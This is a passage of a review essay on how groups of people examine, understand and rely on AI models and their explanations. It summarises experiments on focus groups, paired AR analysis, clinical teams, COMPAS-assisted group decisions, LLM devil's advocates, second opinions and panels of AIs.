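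An AI assistant may miss what people convey by pointing at a chart, and it may change a shared chart without everyone noticing. Brehmer and colleagues recommend showing clearly what the assistant has changed. They also propose comparing assistants that wait for a request with ones that comment alongside the chart and ones that change it without being asked.

Better experiments will be hard to run because researchers would need to record speech, gestures and actions from several people in different places, often on different devices. They also can't easily ask participants to think aloud while talking to each other. Brehmer and colleagues warn that simulated tasks with assigned roles and low stakes are unlikely to reveal how expertise and familiarity between colleagues affect joint analysis. This limitation applies to students solving a fictional murder in an hour. Brehmer and colleagues therefore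 also call for long-term studies of people who analyze data together at work.

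## Do people understand a model better when they examine it together?

The available studies do not show that people understand a model better when they examine it together. In the closest comparison, people who worked alone solved more tasks about a model correctly than people in groups. Group members did explain things to each other and share knowledge and experience that others lacked. In most of these studies, people jointly examined a model or explanations of one, so the evidence is direct, but much of the material was text. An experiment on programming with an AI provides only indirect evidence.

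A clean test would randomly assign people to study the same display alone or together, then question each person separately. If three loan officers answered as a group, they could correctly name education as the largest contribution even if only one of them knew how to read the chart. The studies that come closest each lack part of this design. An earlier experiment on predicting reoffending found little difference in understanding between groups and individuals, but its participants were making decisions with an AI, not examining how it worked.

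### Eight groups and twelve individuals

In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) had 43 people study a system that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. Thirty-one met in eight focus groups of three to five people, and the other 12 worked alone. None had technical knowledge of machine learning. Some groups consisted of job counselors and trainers, others of job-seekers, and others of people with no direct stake in the system.

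A private company built the system for Austria's public employment agency between 2015 and 2021. The agency put it on hold after privacy objections and never used it on real cases. The system is a logistic regression model that predicts a person's chance of finding work from facts such as age, education, nationality and work history. A chance above 66% counts as high and one below 25% as low. Counselors would have used the result to help decide what support to offer, and could have overruled it only by giving a reason.

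The study used 36 printed explanation sheets, each with a question and a short answer. Equal numbers covered the data, how the model worked, how counselors used it and the background to its introduction. All participants started with an overview and some basic sheets and could ask for more detailed ones. Some sheets included charts or colored shapes, but most relied on text, so the study is better evidence about explanations in general than about visualizations.

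Participants then solved four tasks about Harald, a fictional job-seeker. They had to say whether he could change the data stored about him, whether his chance was high, medium or low, what support he would receive, and whether he could appeal. The averages below come from the scores and education levels that Schmude and colleagues list for each participant.

| | Alone | In groups |
|---|---|---|
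| Tasks solved, all participants (of 4) | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Tasks solved, participants with a university education (of 4) | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Participants with a university education | 11 of 12 | About half of 31 |
| Minutes for reading the explanations | 20 | 15 |
| Minutes for the tasks | 20 | 15 |

Most groups did little better than guessing. The members of seven of the eight groups solved an average of about 1.8 of the four tasks, compared with about 1.7 for someone guessing at random, since two tasks had two possible answers and two had three. The other group, a team of job trainers and their colleagues, solved all four.

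People who worked alone often calculated Harald's exact chance of employment. No group did this, and even the most successful one made an educated guess. Individuals also asked for at least as many explanations as whole groups did, and some read through an entire category at once. Schmude and colleagues suggest that people concentrate better without others distracting them.

The comparison can't establish whether examining a model together helps people understand it, because the researchers did not assign people to groups at random. They recruited several groups through organizations whose members had much less education than the people who worked alone. Among people with a university education, the gap in scores is only about 0.3 tasks. People who worked alone also had five more minutes to read and five more for the tasks, because the groups needed ten minutes for a joint decision at the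 end. Members of a group influenced each other's answers, so the study has eight independent group results rather than 31.

Several groups had members with degrees, so education alone doesn't explain why no group calculated the exact chance. The extra time might explain it. These groups did worse than an average person working alone, and that is an easier standard to meet than the pooled results of several people working separately.

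Participants' ratings of their own understanding hardly changed overall. After the explanations, 20 of the 43 gave the same rating as before, 12 gave a higher one and 11 a lower one. Many still said in interviews that they had learned something. Schmude and colleagues think people rate their understanding relative to how much they believe there is to know. Someone can feel well informed after a newspaper-style introduction, then less so after an overview of 36 explanations shows how much the introduction left out.

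### How one group succeeded and then got stuck

A conversation among four people in the employment field shows what a group can add. One of them read out a sheet comparing two invented job-seekers. Schifteh had a degree and would work in information technology, but the system gave her a 30% chance of employment. It gave Martin, a cleaner with only compulsory schooling, a 52% chance. A second member found this odd because the technology sector needed people with Schifteh's English and specialist knowledge. The first then noticed that the system also lowered Schifteh's score because of the part of the city she lived in.

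The group's experience of the job market gave its members a reason to question the two scores on the sheet. Someone without that experience might have accepted Schifteh's score. The conversation also drew in another member, who had been reading something else, so the whole group had an example to return to later.

The same group got stuck when it tried to work out Harald's chance. One member said the calculation required an exact weight for each feature. Another suggested estimating it from Schifteh's case, since she had a 30% chance despite two minuses, and a third agreed that Harald's chance must be above 25%. The first member still wanted to know how to calculate the chance and why the general weights differed from those in the exact calculation, but the group never worked this out.

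Participants had to request a more detailed sheet to see the exact weights, and the researchers blame their own design for hiding such important information. But people working alone had to find the same sheet, and many did. In the group, once two people agreed on a plausible estimate, they may have seen no need to keep searching. Kaur and colleagues found that individuals also stop at the first answer that seems good enough. A group can make stopping easier, because a second person's agreement feels like a check even if that person hasn't looked at anything new.

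Good discussions also did not always lead to good answers. Three job counselors and trainers went through Harald's features one by one to decide which he could change, and debated what "change" meant. Schmude and colleagues present this as an example of successful collaboration, but none of the three solved more than two of the four tasks.

### Familiarity and discouragement

Schmude and colleagues attribute much of the difference between groups to how well their members knew and trusted each other. Helpful exchanges were especially common in two groups of job counselors and trainers who already knew each other. People asked for help with numbers, and others explained them. In a group from a civil society organization, one member thanked another for working through "a math problem".

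Discouragement was most common in the two groups of job-seekers. One person said, "I'm too stupid for that", and another felt that everything had already been said. Nobody brought them back into the discussion, and people in these groups gave up on explanations they found difficult. One of them compared the texts to letters from a court, in which every word was familiar but the context was not.

Strangers are plausibly more afraid of looking foolish in front of each other, but the job-seekers also had less formal education on average than the counselors and less professional knowledge of employment services, so the study can't separate the effect of familiarity from these differences. Familiarity also wasn't enough by itself, since the members of the group that got stuck on Harald's chance knew each other well but solved only two or three tasks each.

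The problem matters because job-seekers are the people the system would have judged. If a public agency holds a meeting to explain such a system, those with the most at stake may be the least likely to admit that they don't understand it. In the 2026 journal version of the study, Schmude and colleagues emphasize that groups relied heavily on their social dynamics. They suggest, among other things, using simpler language, designing the explanations with job-seekers, and first giving a group an easy joint task to build trust, but they did not test these suggestions.

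### Changing each other's minds

At the end, each group had ten minutes to decide whether the agency should use the system. Seven groups rejected it and one accepted it. Participants also voted privately before they saw the explanations and again at the end. Eleven of the 31 people in groups changed their private vote, compared with two of the 12 individuals.

In one group, a member who first supported the system turned against it after reading how it weighted people's features. The system favored men over women and counted care duties against women only. Two other supporters also changed their votes. This is close to the ideal case, in which one person finds an important fact and the rest respond to it.

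In a group of four retired volunteers, the votes moved the other way, for weaker reasons, and all four ended up supporting the system. The members had looked mainly at explanations of the data and paid little attention to how the model weighted it. One argued that a flawed system was better than a counselor who dislikes you. Another agreed to vote yes but said this was "not because I've changed my mind". Schmude and colleagues see signs of groupthink, in which people put agreement ahead of careful argument, but they hesitate to use the label because the members openly expressed their doubts.

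A third group disagreed about what the data could show. One member argued that the system would start from fixed facts, such as four years of schooling. Others replied that someone with little schooling could still be well educated, and that the data gave an incomplete or even false picture of a person. They did not reach a consensus, so they took a majority vote. The discussion showed that they disagreed about how to represent people, which a more accurate account of the model's weights would not have resolved.

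There is no correct answer to whether the agency should use the system, so a changed vote doesn't show better understanding. A group's decision can also misrepresent its members' views. One group of job-seekers rejected the system, but three of its five members privately voted for it afterward.

People who worked alone often said they missed hearing other views. Schmude and colleagues therefore recommend combining individual and group work. Participants could first study the numbers alone and then discuss what the system would mean for people. Mark and colleagues similarly suggest that one person look for findings in data and another check them. Neither team compared its proposal with the alternatives.

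### Two people around a floating scatterplot

In *Is It My Turn?*, Benk, Weibel and colleagues (2022) come closer to a truly shared visualization. They paired nine business professionals with nine students who had taken university courses on business analytics. In each pair, the professional played a bank's risk officer and the student played its machine-learning engineer. Both wore augmented-reality headsets, which add computer images to the wearer's view of the room. They could both see and control the same three-dimensional scatterplot above a table. Each dot represented a loan applicant, and its color showed the model's prediction.

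The pairs could change what the axes showed, open an applicant's details and see the model's accuracy. They could also create counterfactual explanations by moving an applicant's dot along an axis. For example, they could find the highest age at which the model would still approve that applicant's loan.

After exploring the display separately, each pair examined the bank's model together and answered questions jointly. About 90% correctly identified the model's type or settings, and all found the correct pattern in the data. The partners then trained and checked a simple model, trained a neural network and explored it with counterfactuals. They answered the later questions separately:

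| Questions answered separately | Risk officers correct | Engineers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which type of error the model was less likely to make | 44% | 56% |
| The pattern in the data | 89% | 56% |
| The purpose of counterfactual explanations | 44% | 67% |

The professionals were better at recognizing patterns, such as the model's tendency to refuse loans to older customers, and the students were better at the technical questions, so partners could have helped each other. But after working side by side, four of the nine students still missed a pattern that eight of the nine professionals had seen, so what one partner knew did not always reach the other. The joint scores on the first task were higher, but its questions were also different, so the drop in scores doesn't show how much the joint answers hid gaps in each partner's understanding.

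Participants were also too confident. They tended to believe that their model performed better than an alternative, although the two were equally accurate. They also rated the idea that counterfactuals explain the whole model at about 5 out of 7. A counterfactual describes only one case, so it might show that one customer would get a loan at age 60, but the result could differ for another customer. Xuan and colleagues found that individuals draw similar unsupported conclusions from explanations, and working with a partner did not prevent such conclusions in this study.

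Benk and colleagues also recorded the sessions and examined six aspects of collaboration:

| Aspect | What happened |
|---|---|
| Group dynamics | The professional usually directed the work and the student operated the display. Students controlled it alone for 10.0 minutes on average and professionals for 4.6. |
| Division of work | Most pairs divided tasks easily. In two sessions, partners left out details of their instructions and became confused. |
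| Common ground and awareness | Partners checked whether they were seeing the same thing about nine times per session. |
| References to the display | Each pair pointed about 23 times and used words such as "here" or "there" about 28 times. |
| Engagement | It was high but fell slightly after about 30 minutes, partly because of tired arms. |
| Reaching agreement | Pairs spent 45% of their time at the display observing and discussing it, and settled disagreements through questions and explanations. |

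In the best exchanges, the partners' different roles helped. One risk officer noticed that the bank's model seemed to refuse people because they were old and that its documentation didn't explain why. The engineer had been ready to move on but agreed they should replace the model.

Both partners could use the display at the same time, but they did so for only about 10% of the session. They usually took turns, and some asked permission before touching anything. In the murder-investigation study by Balakrishnan and colleagues, pairs did best when both could control the diagram. Benk's recordings suggest that shared control may help more by letting either partner take over to test an idea than by letting both work at once.

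The researchers had told everyone that the display was synchronized, yet partners kept checking, for instance by asking whether the other person also had age on the same axis. These questions often interrupted the analysis. Designers might save users time by adding a visible sign that both people have the same view, though a partner who asks about an axis may also catch a misreading of it.

The study can't show that sharing the display improved understanding, because nobody used it alone and no pair worked with separate displays. Completing the tasks is also weak evidence of understanding, since the software trained a model only when a pair chose the right settings. Pairs who knew less about machine learning did worst and had more trouble working together. Prior knowledge may therefore have helped pairs collaborate, rather than collaboration helping them learn.

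### Teams of doctors

Hospitals offer a more realistic setting because specialists already meet there to discuss difficult cases. In *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026) ran 16 simulated meetings at four hospitals in Denmark and Norway. The 28 participants included surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists. Their teams discussed patients using either the usual written notes or a structured display of the patient's data, each with or without a model's estimate of the patient's risk of dying within a year.

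Of the 24 clinicians who answered questionnaires, 67% preferred the display and the model together. The median rating for the clarity of the model's results was 6 out of 7 with the display and 5 without it. Some clinicians said that the tool would help different specialties reach a better shared understanding of a patient's risk. They also wanted to be able to overrule it when they had information about the patient that it lacked.

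These are opinions about understanding, and the study did not test whether anyone understood the model. In the decisions that Bräuner and colleagues list, teams put a patient in the same risk group as the model in 36 of 48 cases when they could see its estimate, and in 41 of 48 when they could not. Seeing the estimate did not obviously bring the teams closer to it, although chance could easily produce a gap this size. Agreement would not have shown that the teams understood the estimate, or that it was right.

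Nineteen of the 28 participants were surgeons, and researchers stood in for missing specialists in five of the meetings. The study also had no condition in which doctors assessed the patients alone, so it can't show what the discussion contributed.

In a hospital, explanations may be useful for more than understanding the model. In *It's Not Just for Trust* (2026), Morrison, Li and colleagues describe a prototype they developed with clinical staff. Its possible uses included exploring treatment options together, communicating with others involved in a patient's care, and supporting health education. An explanation that starts a useful conversation about treatment could be worth having even if people learn little about the model from it.

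### Learning beside another person and an AI

Having a partner may change how carefully people treat an AI's output. Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* with ten pairs of computer-science students who already knew each other. The evidence is indirect because the students were solving programming problems, not examining a model.

Each student spent 17 minutes in each of three arrangements. In one, two partners and one AI assistant shared a conversation and a code editor. In another, the partners shared the editor but each had a private assistant. In the third, each student worked alone with an assistant. The assistant gave hints and sometimes spoke up without being asked.

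| | Alone with AI | Partner and shared AI | Partner and private AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported collaborative learning, compared with working alone | – | +0.93 | +0.55 |
| Feeling of responsibility to understand the AI's suggestions (1–7) | 2.8 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Share of code written by the AI | 23.1% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Parts of the problem completed (of 3) | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Both increases in self-reported learning were significant, and so was the fall in AI-written code. Students felt far more responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions when they shared the assistant, and one said that being watched made copying code without understanding it feel immature. Students also gave reasons for their proposals when they had a partner, but never when alone with the AI. But one pair who spoke little still took 56% of their code from the AI.

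The learning scores may not reflect how much people learned. The questionnaire asked about collaborative learning, so people without a human partner had an obvious reason to give lower ratings, and nobody took a test afterward. The number of parts completed did not differ significantly, so two people together produced about as much as one person with an AI. Daryanto and colleagues also had no pairs working without an AI, so they can't show what the assistant added.

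If the effect carries over to model visualizations, people who share an AI helper might be less willing to accept its explanation of a chart without understanding it. A loan officer who asks a private assistant what a SHAP bar means can move on after the answer, but one who reads the answer with a colleague may have to explain it. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI systems, reports that teams had more trust and cohesion and performed better when people and the AI shared one view of the work than when their information was separate. Neither result shows that people read a model's charts more accurately.

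### Explanations designed for groups

Most explanations of models are designed for a single reader. In *XAI for Group-AI Interaction*, Naiseh, Webb and colleagues propose changes that groups might need, but they report no experiment.

A group examining a model may include both a statistician and someone who has never heard of a feature attribution, so one proposal is to offer the same explanation in several formats. Members may also treat everyone's opinion as equally good even when one of them knows much more, a tendency called equality bias. An explanation could counter this by showing whose expertise is relevant. To discourage groupthink, a display could show uncertainty and more than one explanation, or the group could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the model.

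Naiseh and colleagues also warn that an explanation can affect how group members treat each other. If it contradicts a senior doctor, others may trust the doctor less, or reject the explanation to avoid a conflict. They therefore want researchers to study each person's understanding of the explanation, and also how information moves through the group and how members resolve disagreements.

*AI Explanations as Boundary Objects* (2026) proposes measures for cases where an explanation passes between people with different knowledge and authority, as in a medical diagnosis. Researchers would assess whether everyone interprets the explanation in the same way, how much work it takes to translate it for the next person, and how easily someone can challenge it. Such measures could detect failures that a test of one reader would miss. But two people can misread a chart in the same way, so researchers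 would still need to ask questions that have right answers.

Even an accurate explanation of a group recommendation can blame one member for it. For example, a service might suggest a horror film to a family and explain that it would have chosen a comedy if Anna had not watched three horror films last month. *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (2026) argues that such explanations must balance usefulness with fairness to each member. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (2025) says that they should not reveal sensitive preferences, and distinguishes explanations for the whole group from those shown to only one member.

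*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people understand explanations of this kind. Its 271 participants saw how five invented friends had rated ten restaurants, and which restaurant a system recommended. Four of the friends had similar tastes and one did not. The system used one of three rules: pick the restaurant with the highest total rating, the most ratings above 3, or the highest minimum rating. Suppose four friends give restaurant A 5 points and the fifth gives it 1, while all five give restaurant B 3. The first rule favors A, by 21 to 15, and so does the second, by four to none. The third favors B, by 3 to 1.

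Participants saw no explanation, a sentence describing the rule, or that sentence with a bar chart of everyone's ratings. They then had to predict recommendations, find changes that would alter them, and spot wrong ones. Neither explanation improved their scores or their perceived understanding, but the choice of rule affected both. The explanations may not have helped because even participants without one could see all the ratings and work out the rule themselves. Participants also worked alone and judged recommendations for other people's dinners, so the experiment doesn't show whether five friends choosing their own dinner could use the chart to resolve a disagreement.

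## Do groups catch more of a model's mistakes, or follow it more?

In the main experiment on this question, groups followed a model more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and their decisions were not significantly more accurate. Researchers have since tried to make people more critical of AI advice by adding a devil's advocate, second opinions or several AIs. These remedies often changed how much people followed the advice, but they rarely improved accuracy. The evidence about visualizations is indirect, because participants saw predictions or written explanations instead of charts of a model. Several of the remedies were tested on individuals, not groups.

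### How discussion can expose or hide an error

Suppose a bank's model wrongly recommends a loan, and three loan officers discuss the applicant. One of them knows that the applicant's employer is about to close. The group will catch the error if that officer speaks up and persuades the others.

A group has more chances than one person to notice an error, but it also has to accept the objection of whoever notices it. If each of three officers independently has a 30% chance of spotting a wrong prediction, at least one will spot it about 66% of the time. If the group then accepts the objection only half the time, it catches about 33% of the errors, hardly more than one officer working alone.

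Discussion can also keep a group from noticing the model's error. Officers who start from the model's prediction may spend their time finding reasons to agree with it, and a member with doubts may keep quiet. The prediction can also break a tie. If one officer wants to approve the loan, another wants to decline it and the third is unsure, following the model is an easy way to end the argument without anyone giving in to a colleague, even though nobody has checked whether the model is right.

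### Judging defendants alone and in groups

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared groups with individuals in an experiment whose plan they had registered in advance. The 326 online participants predicted whether criminal defendants would commit another crime within two years, with advice from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several US states have used to assess this risk.

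Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race and number of earlier crimes, along with COMPAS's yes-or-no prediction. They first practiced on eight defendants and learned what had happened to each one, so they could see that COMPAS was right about only five. They then judged six more without feedback and earned a bonus of 40 cents for each correct answer.

In this second part, 93 people worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups. Group members discussed each defendant in a text chat and had to agree on an answer. Every group started with three people, but 43 groups shrank to two because someone dropped out or stopped taking part.

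| | Alone | In groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed COMPAS in all | 60% | 73% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Understanding of COMPAS (1 is perfect, 0 is none) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Confidence when correctly overruling COMPAS (1–5) | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Correct decisions about Black defendants | 48% | 57% |
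| Correct decisions about white defendants | 62% | 59% |

The differences in reliance were all significant, but those in overall accuracy and understanding were not. COMPAS's predictions were correct for 57% of the defendants in the pool for these cases. In 100 such cases, groups would follow about seven more correct predictions and about six more wrong ones than individuals would, so the benefit and harm nearly cancel out. Someone who always followed COMPAS would have done about as well as the groups.

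Groups were also no better at telling good advice from bad. Individuals followed COMPAS 10 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 8 points for groups.

Some of the groups' extra reliance could come from combining opinions. If three people each follow correct advice 63% of the time and vote independently, the majority will follow it about 69% of the time. For wrong advice, the same calculation gives about 55%, but the groups followed it 68% of the time. Working in a group therefore seems to have made people accept COMPAS's mistakes more often than voting independently would have.

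The chat logs suggest how this happened. Many groups opened their discussion with COMPAS's prediction, and some members cited it to support their opinions. Others used it to break ties. One person wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The chat's design may have contributed, because every chat began with an automatic message repeating the prediction, and people working alone did not see this message.

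Some groups did reject COMPAS's prediction. In one, the first person to write was undecided and mentioned the prediction. Another member objected that the defendant had only one prior offense, committed as a juvenile, and the rest agreed. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups tend to follow the model when members have weak, conflicting opinions, and overrule it when one member strongly disagrees. This would explain why groups were more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled COMPAS, even though they did so less often.

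Groups were fairer by one measure. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while for groups the gap was 2 points. This is surprising because groups relied more on COMPAS, which wrongly flagged 44% of the Black defendants in the pool who did not reoffend and 11% of the white ones. But groups did not differ significantly from individuals on the other measures of fairness, including the racial gap in how often they wrongly predicted that someone would reoffend.

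The comparison has some weaknesses. Assignment was not fully random, because 22 of the people who worked alone were meant to join a group but could not find one in time. The participants were also anonymous strangers without relevant expertise, and all members of a group saw the same facts, so they had less to offer each other than colleagues who each know something different. In Balakrishnan's murder investigations, pairs in which both people had all the evidence discussed it less and showed more confirmation bias.

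### What a chart might change

Participants in this experiment saw no charts or other explanations of COMPAS's predictions. To measure understanding, the researchers asked them how much each of the eight facts influenced COMPAS, then compared their answers with how strongly each fact was related to COMPAS's predictions. Both groups and individuals scored close to zero. Participants could only guess from a handful of predictions, so the similar scores don't show whether a group would learn more than an individual from a visualization such as a SHAP chart.

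A chart might help a group catch a model's errors. If a long bar showed that race had raised a defendant's predicted risk, a member who doubted the prediction could point to it. But a chart that looked reasonable could also give the group another reason to agree with a wrong prediction. Richer advice had a similar effect on individuals in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where they followed an AI more but were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

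### Groups whose members think differently

Chiang and colleagues also explored whether groups relied less on COMPAS when their members had different thinking styles. Before the experiment, participants had judged eight defendants without advice. The researchers used these judgments to estimate how much each person's predictions depended on a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. They counted a group as varied if no two members weighed these factors similarly.

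The 13 varied groups followed COMPAS in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups, but they were not significantly more accurate. They also treated defendants who differed only in race less equally, more often predicting that the white defendant would reoffend.

People with different views may be less willing to defer to a prediction, but they can't tell who is right just by disagreeing. The result is also uncertain because there were so few varied groups and people weren't randomly assigned to them. Group size may also have affected the result. A group of two was varied if its members differed, while in a group of three every pair had to differ, so the varied groups probably included more groups of two.

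### Do other groups behave the same way?

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow an automated aid's wrong instruction when other information contradicted it, and to miss a problem that the aid had failed to report. Training about these errors made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing unreported problems.

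Natali and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion after an experiment with logic puzzles and a simulated AI assistant. The assistant helped both individuals and groups perform better, but groups seemed to rely on it less, judging by people's reports and error rates. One plausible reason is that people can check the answer to a logic puzzle. A group member who finds a mistake can demonstrate it to the others, whereas nobody judging a defendant can prove what that person will do in the next two years. This is a conjecture, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

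The AI's part in the discussion may also matter. In *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023), ten pairs of English teachers ranked student essays together with an AI that had an equal vote. A trained model produced the AI's scores and explanations, while a hidden person decided when it would ask or answer questions. The teachers valued the AI's opinion and thought it could make the decision more objective, but it played only a secondary role because it could not follow the discussion or consider their arguments. These teachers knew the subject and formed their own rankings before hearing the AI's. Chiang's participants had neither advantage, which may be why COMPAS influenced them more.

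### A devil's advocate

Naiseh and colleagues proposed using a devil's advocate as one remedy for groupthink. A person might find the role uncomfortable or argue without conviction. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to the language model GPT-3.5-turbo.

The 350 participants formed 120 groups and again predicted whether defendants would reoffend. This time, members made their own predictions before seeing an AI's prediction and discussing the case. Afterward, they answered again, and the majority's answer became the group's decision.

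Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, the devil's advocate opposed either the AI's prediction or the answer most members gave at first. One version posted three short criticisms at the start, while an interactive version also replied during the discussion whenever someone supported the position it opposed.

Only the interactive version that opposed the AI made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 on a standardized scale, or roughly seven percentage points at most. The evidence is weak because the plausible range, 0.002 to 0.269, starts just above zero. Comparing four versions with the control group also made a chance result more likely.

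None of the versions significantly changed how often groups followed wrong advice. The improvement in accuracy came mainly from cases similar to the AI's training data. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of that data, and the AI was right about only three of the eight such defendants in the experiment. The devil's advocate did not reliably improve groups' decisions in these cases, where they most needed help. The researchers suggest that it might do better with information about the training data, since it received only the AI's predictions.

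Groups with the successful version had longer discussions, but their members rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' contributions as less precise and less useful than members of groups without a devil's advocate did. An organization that chose a tool based on users' ratings of how well their group worked could therefore reject the only version that improved accuracy.

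Some participants found the devil's advocate's questions interesting, while others grew tired of its repetition. People who already disagree with their group may welcome it most. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said a similar tool made them feel less alone in holding a different opinion. But the tool's effect on decisions was subtle, and some junior members doubted it was worth the mental effort.

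### A second opinion

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested a simpler remedy, showing people someone else's answer next to the AI's. Participants in the three experiments worked alone, so the experiments isolate one part of group work, learning that another person agrees or disagrees. Participants judged whether 20 movie reviews were positive or negative, and the AI was right about 15 of them. The second opinions came from people who had answered in advance and who agreed with the AI to different degrees.

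In the first experiment, with 428 participants, second opinions reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. When the second opinions usually matched the AI's answers, overreliance fell by about 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by about 6. Over the 20 reviews, people accepted on average about 0.6 fewer of the AI's five wrong answers but rejected about 0.9 more of its 15 right ones. If the same rates held for other AIs, these second opinions would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time.

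People followed the AI less when the other person disagreed with it, even when the AI was right. They saw only the person's answer, not the reasons for it, so they couldn't judge which argument was better.

The second experiment, with 516 participants, labeled the same second opinions as coming from either a person or another AI. The label made no significant difference. Underreliance rose with all four kinds of second opinion, and overreliance fell with three. Accuracy did not improve with any of them and fell significantly with two.

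In the third experiment, with 336 participants, people saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. Just over a third of those with this option used it. The most promising result came from 31 people who asked at least once and whose second opinions usually matched the AI's answers. Their overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% for similar people without the option, and their underreliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was higher, at 73% compared with 69%, but not significantly. The people who asked may have been more careful to begin with, and matching them on characteristics such as age and education would not fully correct for that.

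### A panel of AIs

When several AIs give advice, people can see whether the AIs disagree. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested panels of AIs with 348 participants in Japan. Each participant worked alone and made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered first, then saw the AIs' advice and could change their answer.

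Each AI was a different decision tree that was right in exactly 70% of cases. The advice came with a short written explanation based on the three features with the largest SHAP contributions. These explanations make the experiment closer to research on model visualizations than the other experiments here, although participants read sentences instead of charts.

People advised by three AIs were more accurate than people advised by one when predicting income (about 74% versus 71%) and dating choices (68% versus 64%), but not when predicting reoffending. People advised by five AIs did not do significantly better than people advised by one on any task. The benefit of three AIs may come from better advice, since the majority view of three is often more accurate than any one of them. People did not become clearly better at deciding when to follow the advice.

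How much a panel agreed had a larger effect on reliance. The table shows what people with three AIs did when their first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Kept a right answer: AIs unanimous | Kept a right answer: one AI dissented | Switched from a wrong answer: AIs unanimous | Switched from a wrong answer: one AI dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
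| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When all three AIs were wrong, most people who had started with the right answer abandoned it. A single dissenting AI made them much more likely to keep it, but also made people less likely to correct a wrong answer when the majority was right. Overall, when people initially disagreed with the majority, they were no more accurate with a dissenting AI than with a unanimous panel, and for income they were significantly less accurate.

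When one of three AIs dissented, people's final answers were still more accurate overall than their first ones. But when a panel of five split three to two, the advice did not improve accuracy, and people often became less confident. Tsuchiya and Baba did not choose which cases the AIs would agree on, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the cases were.

Agreement between AIs can also mislead people who work in teams. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from several AIs. Teams that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. Teams more often missed good advice. When a team started with a wrong answer and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the right answer from another AI 64.5% of the time.

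### Voting without discussion

People can also combine their judgments without discussing them, so that nobody feels pressure to agree. Voting works best when people make different mistakes, because a majority can't correct an error that most voters share. If everyone uses the same AI, they might all repeat its errors.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, found the opposite. Without AI help, individuals were right 67.8% of the time, and majority votes combining their separate diagnoses were right 70.5% of the time. The votes would have reached 75.6% if people's errors had been independent, so shared errors lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. When people had AI help while diagnosing, the loss was only about 2 points, because their remaining errors were less alike. But they worked separately, and the chat logs from Chiang's groups suggest that discussing an AI's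 prediction could make people's answers more alike again.
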